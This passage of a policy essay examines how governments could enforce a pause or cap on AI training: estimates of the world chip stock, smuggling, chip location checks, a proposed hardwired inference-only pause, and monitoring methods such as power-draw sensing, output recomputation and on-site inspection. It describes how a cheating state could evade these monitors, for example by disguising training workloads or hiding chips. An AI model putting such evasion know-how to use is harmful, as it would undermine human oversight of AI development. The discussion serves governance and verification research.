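The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. In January 2026 its estimate passed 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google held around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. In July the New York Times also gave a total of about 20 million, though it was counting chips rather than H100-equivalents, and expected the number to double about every nine months, according to the newsletter *Weekly*.

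Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of this hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about a million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by then, and the five leading American developers together about 6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, so a register of chip owners would not show who could train a frontier model unless it also listed the cloud companies' customers.

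Knowing who owns a chip does not tell you where it is. Barnett is probably right that the vast majority of AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, given how much the five big companies own. But the 2025 survey he cites, by Pilz and colleagues, covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that Epoch's map of large data centres still covers a minority of the stock. Outsiders therefore have little idea how much computing power is in sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, which inspectors would struggle to find.

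### Why the absolute number matters more than the share

Locating 99% of the world's chips could still leave officials far from finished, depending on how much training the remaining 1% could support.

In a large training run an H100 spends much of its time waiting for data, so suppose it achieves 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip delivers 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A thousand chips deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025, would need about 145,000 chips for 100 days, or about 40,000 for a year.

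With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the untracked remainder could do the following:

| Share of the stock untracked | H100-equivalents | Training possible in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 1% | 200,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The missing 1% of chips could train a model as large as any from 2025. Reaching MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days takes only about 290 chips, or one in every 70,000.

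The problem can also get worse while the share of the stock outside the five big American companies falls. That share fell from 37% to 29% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but if the total was doubling every nine months, the computing power outside those companies still roughly quadrupled.

Public statistics are much too coarse to show whether chips are missing. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's own chips alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread almost ten times the 145,000 in the example. Its totals also leave out unsold inventory. A government would need lists of serial numbers, which manufacturers and large buyers can supply but outside researchers cannot.

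These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because untracked chips can be used for a training run only if someone can make them work together. Two hundred thousand chips spread among a thousand owners are far less useful than the same number in one building, though methods for training across many sites are narrowing the difference.

One large building is also hard to hide. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's leaders, points to the power lines, heat and cooling equipment, which satellites can see. A state could put the chips inside a mountain and run them on diesel, but 10,000 advanced chips would need about a tank truck of fuel every day, so 145,000 would need about 15 truckloads a day. A thousand H100s would be easier to hide because, with cooling and other overheads, they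 use about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,100 American homes and less than many ordinary factories.

### Where untracked chips come from

Smuggling is the best-documented source. Grunewald and Fist, whom Epoch AI cites, estimate that smugglers shipped over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024, though they are very unsure of the number. Reports for 2025 suggest at least tens of thousands more. Epoch AI observes that this is far too few to close the gap with American companies, which own millions. But it is still a lot for anyone who wants to restrain AI. If all 100,000 were H100s in one place, they could do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 100 days. If they were all A100s, which are about a third as fast, they could still pass the 10²⁶ FLOP at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply.

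Prosecutors see only part of the illegal chip trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. At $30,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips.

Statistician William Fithian is more optimistic about finding chips in general. In his Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, he argues that such expensive equipment leaves a long paper trail, since a business that hides $10 million of computers from the tax authorities loses a large deduction. This seems right for ordinary companies, but it is much less reassuring about smuggled chips, whose buyers have reasons to avoid records, or about a government's own purchases, which it can classify.

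Legal exports can also put chips out of sight of the authorities that would enforce restraint. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory, to approved customers in China. By April the company was preparing to export it, according to Epoch AI. Sales may have stayed small, since Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August forecast. American officials would know who first bought a licensed chip, but they would then depend on the Chinese authorities to tell them where it went. Relying on them might be good enough under an agreement between the two countries, but it would not be if the United States pursued restraint without China's help.

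Governments may create untracked stocks themselves. Barnett expects that some states, seeing a prohibition coming, would buy chips early and hide them. Negotiations over a limit could therefore prompt hoarding that makes the limit hard to enforce, which is a good reason to start registering chips before anyone proposes to restrict them. States may also have many chips in military data centres and refuse to let foreigners count them. Even a government that knows exactly what its own bases contain may be unable to convince a rival, who may suspect that they hold far more chips than they do.

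Barnett thinks the wide spread of chips might be effectively irreversible. Chips hidden in a few facilities are easier to recover, because a government that changed its mind could open those facilities. In both cases the problem shrinks a little as chips age, since some fail and newer ones use less power for the same work. But old chips can still run, and companies may sell them to smaller buyers when they replace their hardware.

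One way to slow the spread of chips is to limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from cloud companies instead. Barnett recommends this because the chips would stay in large sites that officials can find, while universities and small firms could still use them. But these users would depend on a few large companies, which could identify them and cut them off.

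### Chips that report their location

A trusted server at a known place can help locate a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond cannot be more than 100 kilometres away. Real networks add delays that make the estimate less precise, but several servers together can usually establish which country a chip is in.

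The location check can catch a chip that an exporter declared for Malaysia and somebody moved to China, but it isn't precise enough for MIRI's draft treaty, which would require officials to know which building a chip is in. The check also depends on a secret key staying inside the chip, so a state with good laboratories might defeat it by extracting the key.

Another problem is that when a chip stops responding, it may have broken or its owner may have disconnected it. Barnett therefore wants governments to require chips that work only while they keep proving their location, with no way to turn the mechanism off. Owners would reasonably worry that a fault or a hacker could shut down a hospital's servers, and foreign customers might suspect that Washington could switch off their hardware at will.

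By 2026 the industry had produced something much weaker. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that would let customers monitor their chips, including roughly where they are. This may help companies keep track of their own chips, but a company that wants to hide chips will not install it. Nvidia has firmly opposed built-in kill switches, which it says would create weaknesses for attackers to exploit. It also had reason to fear losing customers, since Chinese regulators had summoned it in July 2025 over suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China.

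The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have location verification before export and require exporters to report suspected diversion. Even if Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027, it would not help locate chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's stock is, or the millions already abroad. It would be a good tool against smuggling but only a first step towards the complete register of chips that strict restraint requires.

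### Why so few companies can make the chips

New chips are easier to track because making them involves several steps that very few companies can perform. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits onto silicon. Each machine weighs around 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and ASML depends on the German firm Zeiss for the mirrors.

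TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses these machines to make almost all of the world's most advanced processors. It then joins each AI processor to stacks of very fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. No other company offers a comparable packaging service at the same scale, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements. Only three companies make the memory, known as high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

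Limiting advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory would suit regulators better than limiting advanced factories, because it would fall mostly on AI. A limit on factories would hit much of the electronics industry unless inspectors could tell one chip design from another. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the growth of AI video, cites an estimate that the four largest designers of AI chips took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. The other 88% went into products such as phones and ordinary computers.

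Controls on high-bandwidth memory alone would miss some processors, however. The American company Cerebras makes a processor the size of a silicon wafer that keeps its data in memory on the chip and can train models without high-bandwidth memory. TSMC manufactures it, so inspectors at the factory would still detect it.

Besides recording new chips, inspectors could halt production at any plant they could not monitor. In the worst case, governments could stop production altogether. The survey *How to Catch a GPU* considers this feasible because there are so few sites, and it sees no way to build a secret factory for frontier chips today because the factory would be too large and complex. It also finds that violators can acquire chips outside the agreement more easily when they need fewer of them, but that there is no particular number at which control over the supply becomes useless. *Is a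 pause enforceable?*, a post announcing the survey, asks whether enforcement as a whole becomes impossible below a certain size of training run.

Governments worry about depending on Taiwan, so they are paying for more chip factories at home, and TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona. Chips are not much harder to track if the same few companies run the new plants, but they would be harder to track if several countries built complete supply chains of their own. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably take over a decade to replicate the chain.

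A new way of making chips could change this more abruptly. Since 2023 Canon has offered a machine that stamps circuit patterns onto silicon instead of printing them with light, and several start-ups are working on other methods. If one succeeded, it might end ASML's monopoly, but a manufacturer would still need an advanced factory for the hundreds of other steps. A process that needed no huge factory would be a much bigger change, because inspectors would lose the short list of sites on which tracking depends, and no policy could restore it. Barnett mentions this possibility but considers it unlikely soon, since new semiconductor processes have taken decades to mature.

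### How far China has come

China has tried hardest to build its own supply chain, mainly because the United States has cut it off from parts of the existing one. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* recounts that the American controls began in 2022, when officials concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

China can already manufacture AI chips in significant numbers. Huawei designs them, and SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, makes them with older lithography machines, which need more steps and produce a larger share of defective chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed. This was largely because official Nvidia exports had paused.

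China is still a long way from independence in chipmaking. Fithian told Nautilus in late 2026 that China could build the second-best kind of lithography machine but still needed other components from abroad. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a more realistic date for one than the official target of 2028. China also lags the Korean and American leaders in high-bandwidth memory. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* still describes the country as short of chips, which is one reason its author thinks American developers could slow down without losing their lead.

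How much this matters depends on whether China takes part in restraint. If it does, inspectors must visit a few more factories, which they can probably manage. If it does not, every advance in Chinese production weakens the pressure the United States and its allies could apply by withholding chips and chipmaking machines. China can apply pressure too, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which the chip industry needs.

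This makes export controls harder to judge than either side usually admits. Barnett wants to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept later verification, so that production stays concentrated. The effect of refusing to sell finished chips is less certain, because it leaves China with fewer chips now but gives Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, whose growth eventually makes the supply chain less concentrated. Selling H200s while withholding the equipment might delay Chinese independence, but it would also put more computing power where American officials cannot see it. On balance, equipment controls look more valuable for keeping the option to restrain AI, because they affect every chip China might make later, whereas a ban on one model of chip loses its effect as domestic production grows.

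### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed using the concentrated chip supply chain for a pause of about ten years. Three of them, all at Berkeley (economist Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday), explain the plan in an article published in several newspapers, including Mint. They call it a hardwired pause because the chips themselves would prevent training.

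Under the plan, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models quickly but could not practically train new ones. Until there were enough inference-only chips, inspectors would register the older chips and check that nobody trained on them. States would then phase the older chips out. Scientists could keep some training-capable chips at internationally governed sites for openly declared research. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, but only if each can verify that the other has paused.

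Only training changes a model's weights, so a designer can leave out or restrict the circuits that calculate and store those changes. In the most thorough version, the designer writes the weights of an approved model permanently into the silicon, so the chip can't run any other model.

At least one such chip exists, the HC1, built by the Toronto start-up Taalas. The chip contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. The company says the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, 74 times as many as an H200, but nobody had published an independent test when the newsletter article *Hardwired* appeared. The model has 8 billion weights and fills a very large chip. At the same density, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would need about 84 chips. Taalas has shown that the idea works for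 a small model, but a frontier model would be a much larger engineering project.

Faults in a permanent model are also hard to fix. The Finnish electronics magazine ETN points out in *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* that nobody can repair or replace the model without making a new chip. If someone found a way around its safeguards, the owner of thousands of these chips would have to filter the model's inputs and outputs or throw the chips away. The HC1 does have room for small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. These could correct some faults, but they could also remove safeguards, so regulators would have to control them too.

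The usual commercial objection is that a better model soon makes such a chip obsolete. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of their article, reply that a pause would remove this problem because better models would stop arriving. That is plausible, but it means few companies will develop the chips at scale before a pause, when they would be most useful. Governments that want this option could pay for the designs in advance.

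Less specialised inference chips would be more flexible but harder to trust, because they could still contribute to training. In one common form of post-training, a model attempts huge numbers of problems and developers train it on its successes. Most of the computation can go into the attempts, which are inference. A developer could run the attempts on inference-only chips and use a much smaller number of training-capable chips to update the weights. Chips that accept only approved models would make this harder, since the model changes after every update.

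The chips already sold are the most serious difficulty. If manufacturers stopped making chips tomorrow, the world would still have about 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for well over a hundred simultaneous runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the first years, the plan would therefore rely on the same registers and inspections as MIRI's draft. Its authors acknowledge in Mint that countries might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive enough census of existing chips. Fithian answers in Nautilus that a cheat would need an enormous number of chips. He estimates that OpenAI used over 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and nobody could easily disguise work on that scale. This argument is strong at the start of a pause but weakens as developers learn to train with less computing power, which is why the authors make the length of the pause depend on efficiency gains.

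Replacing the old chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the present stock would cost around $600 billion to buy, though newer chips provide the same computing power for less and owners would have replaced most of the stock within a decade anyway. More immediately, the supply of new capacity would shrink until factories had switched over. Existing customers might then pay more for slower service, and whoever owned the approved models could charge high prices because no newer competitor could appear. The authors want regulators to stop the owners from exploiting that lack of competition.

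*We need a hardware moratorium now*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, makes a simpler version of the case. It argues that inspectors can verify a halt in chip production but not limits on software or computing power. One reader doubted that the post could be so confident, and asked how hard it would be to hide training on chips spread over many places. The hardwired pause addresses this objection better than a production halt alone because it also removes the old chips, though only after several years.

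Unlike a limit on training, stopping production does keep the stock of chips from growing during a pause. If companies kept buying training-capable chips and the stock doubled every nine months, a three-year pause would end with sixteen times as much hardware as at the start. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, finds that this growth lets a country that cheats sooner reach the level of AI capability at which the pause began. It also lets everyone move faster once the pause ends.

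*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models that second effect for a single developer. A 12-month pause at the start adds about 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, while the developer waits, but avoids about 0.20 afterwards. Pauses that begin after about 13 months make matters worse. The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that danger rises in proportion to the speed of development. If danger rises faster, the rapid catch-up after the pause could add risk, and a pause that also stopped hardware growth would look considerably better.

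If a country wanted to leave a hardwired pause, its factories would still be running, because they would have kept making inference chips. It could switch them back to an older training-capable design and probably have new chips within months, but rebuilding a stock of millions would take far longer. Other countries would have that time to notice and respond, provided their inspectors still had access to the factories.

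## Checking what the chips are used for

A register of chips shows where training could happen, but not whether it is happening. If governments wanted to stop training but still let people use existing models, someone would have to check what millions of registered chips were doing. Inference-only chips would remove much of this work, but replacing the existing chips with them would take years.

### Why training and inference are hard to tell apart

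Barnett's regime permits inference on existing models, so monitoring has to catch forbidden training without disrupting ordinary service. Training and inference run on the same chips and share much of their arithmetic, since every training step includes the calculation that inference performs. The overlap is greatest in reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems.

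MIRI's draft treaty would allow some training, so an inspector who detects training still has to find out how big the run is and whether officials approved it. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats classifying work as training or inference as only a supplement to more detailed checks.

Checking what chips are used for is much harder when the operator is a state. Computer security normally relies on trusting somebody, such as the chip's designer or the cloud company. Under an agreement between rivals, all of them might work together to deceive the inspectors. Barnett adds that monitoring can fail even if nobody defeats it, because states may stop relying on it once they think somebody could. But he classes this loss as reversible, presumably because better instruments could restore confidence.

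### Four claims and six layers

In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, an operator declares its large clusters and what it has run on them. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- the declared work happened as described;
- that work complied with the rules;
- the declared clusters did nothing else;
- there are no undeclared clusters.

Anyone trying to cheat will choose whichever of these the inspectors check least well, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Ruling out undeclared clusters mostly requires tracking chips, but checking the other claims requires some way of observing what the chips do.

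Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, sensors for signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each could in principle cover all four claims. Combining them helps because they fail for different reasons. With invented numbers, if three independent layers each had a 70% chance of catching a violation, all three would miss it about 3% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). But a capable state may be able to defeat several layers at once, and in the worst case three would be no better than one.

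They think the layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably get around the technical layers until research advances a good deal. Their scheme also covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A run at the MIRI draft's ceiling needs only a few hundred chips, so even a full set of layers might not catch it.

### People and records

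Inspectors can ask staff what they are working on, and staff can report violations without being asked. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, and having them meet inspectors regularly in person so that nobody can easily silence them. Frontier projects have had many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini.

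These methods need almost no new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. If nobody reports a violation, there may be none, or the government may have picked a small, loyal team and be watching it closely. There will also be fewer witnesses if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

Inspectors can compare logs of computing jobs, invoices and cash flows with the declarations and with what people tell them. A company that claimed to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, for example, would face questions. But an audit mainly shows that the documents agree with each other. Baker and colleagues class financial audits as a supplement because operators can forge documents, though forgery is riskier when the people who know about it can talk to inspectors.

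### Measuring traffic and electricity

Instruments outside the chips can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's records. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would compute hashes of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspectors.

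Random checks are efficient because the number needed does not depend on the total traffic. If 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record with a probability of about 96% (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). If 0.01% were false, reaching the same probability would take about 32,000 checks.

The gateway is still a design, though its inventors think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. It would make the results of secret work hard to get out of the building, but would not directly prevent the work. This is a serious limitation if a dangerous model could be useful without leaving the building where it was trained.

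A chip's electricity use can show what kind of work it is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work running on it. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. When they disguised training in four ways, a detector that had no examples of the disguise being tested still caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an additional rule. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

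The chip's own sensors can provide similar readings more cheaply. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari that reached about 98% accuracy this way, but only 43% against the hardest disguise it tested. The operator's software reports these readings and could falsify them, which is a more basic weakness. An external probe avoids this problem, but inspectors need physical access to the hardware and a way to protect the probe.

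In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector to recognise permitted work and flag everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on one chip, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would trigger alarms on many chips at once. But the result does not show that the method is ready for a data centre, partly because the experiment used a very small model, with 168 million weights.

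The method depends on recordings of the permitted work that nobody has tampered with. Inspectors will notice if they leave out a permitted activity, because the detector will raise constant alarms. But if the operator corrupts the recordings, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

A meter for a whole data centre would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. During a large training run, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter taking at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight kinds of disguise worked against it, and over a full day the meter still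 detected at least 87% of runs using that disguise. In small training experiments, the same disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93–267%.

If these figures held in real data centres, a cheat would need two to nearly four times as much compute and would still have a poor chance of success. That would be a useful deterrent, although roughly a year of algorithmic progress would offset the extra compute. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real site, and they warn that other workloads with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector.

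### Chips that certify their own work

A chip could itself provide evidence of what it was used for. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data without revealing the data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to evaluate AI safety in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

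Certificates would in principle prove more than any other method because they would come from inside the computation, but they would be only as trustworthy as the chip. Baker and colleagues note that in 2024 people found 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies of this kind from Intel and AMD. Engineers often cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. A state might also influence the companies that design or make its chips. Certificates therefore seem to need a later generation of hardware, unless governments are willing to rely on chips that a determined adversary can probably break.

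### Recomputing a sample of outputs

Inspectors can check declared inference by repeating some of it. They record what goes into and out of a server, choose a sample of those records, and run the declared model on the same inputs using computers they trust. If the results match the recorded outputs, the declared model almost certainly produced those outputs.

The same model gives slightly different numbers on different machines because computers round off as they calculate, and adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Inspectors have therefore had to accept approximate matches, which could let an operator hide something in the discrepancies.

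In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that much of this room can be removed. He reproduced results exactly on unmodified software by recording details such as the type of chip, the software versions, and how many requests the server was handling at once. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. He also predicted the exact results of several types of Nvidia chip with a program running on ordinary processors, so inspectors might not need the same hardware.

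Recomputation shows where the outputs came from, but not that the server did nothing else. It also requires access to the model, which is a company's most valuable secret. Inspectors could rerun the computations in a sealed facility that both sides guard, or researchers might find a way to split a model so that the part inspectors see is useless by itself.

### Three conditions for slowing training quickly

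Governments might have to act before most of these tools are ready. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026), written after about a week of research, gives the most useful estimate of what they would need. He looked for methods that could be added to existing data centres and that don't rely on trusting the hardware already there.

The obvious approach is to slow the connections between servers, as in MIRI's draft. Clymer thinks engineers could do this securely with a year's notice. He suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes a second for each rack of about 100 chips, and estimates that Google's text traffic needs only about 20. But he doubts that slower connections alone would limit training much, because reinforcement learning needs little communication between servers and developers are finding ways to reduce what other training needs. If he is right, the slower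 connections in MIRI's draft are a weaker safeguard than they appear.

He would be confident of a substantial slowdown, given today's training methods, only if at least one of these conditions also held:

- Inspectors can account for more than 95% of a server's computation as declared work.
- Inspectors have the servers' memory wiped every few minutes.
- Recomputation reduces the hidden capacity of outputs, meaning the share that could carry undeclared information, to below 0.01%.

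The 95% figure is based on the assumption that a state could hide around 5% of its chips anyway. If secret work on declared servers amounts to less than that, it adds little to what the state can already do. To check how much capacity is left for secret work, inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work, measure how much computing it requires, and compare this with the servers' total capacity.

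Wiping memory works because an undeclared model would have to be loaded again after each wipe. Even a small model of 3 gigabytes would take about eight hours to load at 100 kilobytes a second, while the approved model could be reloaded through a separate fast channel. But the wipe would have to erase more than 99.99% of the memory, which Clymer thinks may be impractical.

To his knowledge, no prototype met any of the three conditions. The recomputation prototypes he knew of left about 1% of outputs open to hidden use, a hundred times the acceptable share. He later became more optimistic and said he thought developers could produce such tools at short notice. He expected some prototypes within months, most likely for recomputation and for a version of the first condition that accounts for memory instead of computation.

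Cankaya's exact matches in June 2026 are real progress towards the third condition. But that condition covers everything that leaves a server, and a model's answers are only part of that. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is meant to close other routes out of the server, so the two methods might work well together. The electrical sensors help less with the first condition, because they show what kind of work a chip is doing but not how much of it was declared.

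Clymer guesses that meeting any one condition would be effective for at least a year before developers found training methods that worked around it. Governments could use that time to build better security into chips. His estimate does not cover the case where AI systems are already doing the research quickly.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think that waiting for such tools is a mistake. The two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, propose Whole-Lab Inspection, in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's frontier companies. The inspectors would work beside the staff and visit data centres, and they could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. They would see roughly what a company's head of security sees,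 but could not change anything.

Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes, so Choussat and Khoja expect granting access to be simple. AI systems could help inspectors read the records. People who understand a project could also enforce rules that can't be enforced by metering power, such as a limit on how long AI agents work unsupervised, or a rule that post-training may improve safety and medical skills but not general programming.

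Inspection is clearly faster to set up. Clymer's measures might take about a year, while a company could open its records to inspectors almost at once. Governments would still have to find enough people who could understand the work, but that seems easier than inventing and installing new devices.

The main drawback of these inspections is that they would expose secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can steal most of them anyway, since researchers change jobs and companies are badly protected against foreign intelligence. This is probably true of many training methods. But theft is slow and incomplete, whereas an inspector would see everything as it happened, and if the agreement collapsed, the country that had been behind would keep what it had learned. Baker and colleagues put much more weight on confidentiality, partly because states have often rejected inspections that exposed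 too much. Whether rivals would accept these inspectors is a political question, but technology that protects secrets would make agreement easier.

The sharpest disagreement is about how reliably inspectors could catch a state that cheats. Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to the nuclear inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases. Chips are harder to monitor than warheads because they can switch from inference to training in moments between visits. Inspectors would also depend on records from computers that the other side controls. A company would struggle to deceive them when hundreds of employees knew the truth, but a government could assign secret work to a few people at a military site. Choussat and Khoja rely on chip records, satellites and electricity data to find such a site. Clymer assumes that some sites would remain hidden, and considers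 hardware-enforced checks the right standard for an international agreement.

Whole-Lab Inspection therefore seems good enough for a government that wants to restrain its own companies, but much less certain to work against a government that wants to cheat. Clymer accepts that reading internal documents is a valid check, and Choussat and Khoja expect inspection to allow time for more sophisticated methods, so starting with inspectors and adding instruments as they mature would fit both views. Inspection would also give officials a great deal of private information, so the rules on what they may look for and whom they may tell would need to be in place from the start.

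### Switching the chips off

If states trusted none of these methods, they could use Barnett's last resort, which is to switch the chips off under inspection. This is much easier to verify than any limit on training. A site with 100,000 H100s uses around 140 megawatts when running, so even a crude power meter would show whether most of the chips were on. Inspectors would learn nothing about a company's models and would not have to decide whether a job was training. However, they would have to stay or return often, because the operator could switch the chips back on, and they would still need to find any undeclared chips.

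A full shutdown would stop a large amount of inference. By Clymer's figures, Google alone was processing about 480 trillion tokens of text a month. But a shutdown can be partial, which makes it more useful. Closing one site of 100,000 chips would idle only about 0.5% of a world stock of 20 million, and Baker and colleagues mention temporary pauses at particular clusters as one response to ambiguous evidence. Closing a few sites would not solve the problem if nobody trusted monitoring anywhere, though, and a government would probably wait for a much more serious emergency before closing them all.

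## Falling compute needs and training spread over many sites

A ceiling on training compute works only while training a dangerous model takes more compute than the ceiling allows. The compute required keeps falling because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less, so even a perfectly enforced ceiling would protect people a little less each year. Researchers are also learning to train a single model on chips in several places, so a limit on the size of each cluster may not limit the size of a training run.

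People call the first trend algorithmic progress, although better training data is part of it. If a new method reaches the same score with half the compute, it counts as twice as efficient. A run's "effective compute" is its actual compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. MIRI's draft treaty sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs. With methods three times as efficient, a run at that ceiling would be equivalent to a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old methods, which is about what DeepSeek-V3 took. Scher and colleagues warned that by the time any agreement took effect, models trained at their ceiling would be more capable than those of 2025, perhaps much more.

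### How fast the requirement falls

Most discussions start from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles or in a standard collection of text called the Penn Treebank. The analysis is based on a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learned from:

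L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error, N the number of weights, D the amount of training data, and E the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate. To account for better methods, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so a model from 2020 counts as larger than a model of the same size from 2015. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth of the two factors shows how much compute the newer methods save. The compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. This means compute efficiency grew about 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

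The estimate covers only pre-training, and predicting the next word is a narrow test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, uses a broader measure that places models that took different tests on a single scale of capability. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold each year. The researchers checked this by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and by measuring how much scores rose over time among models whose training compute was within a factor of about 1.4.

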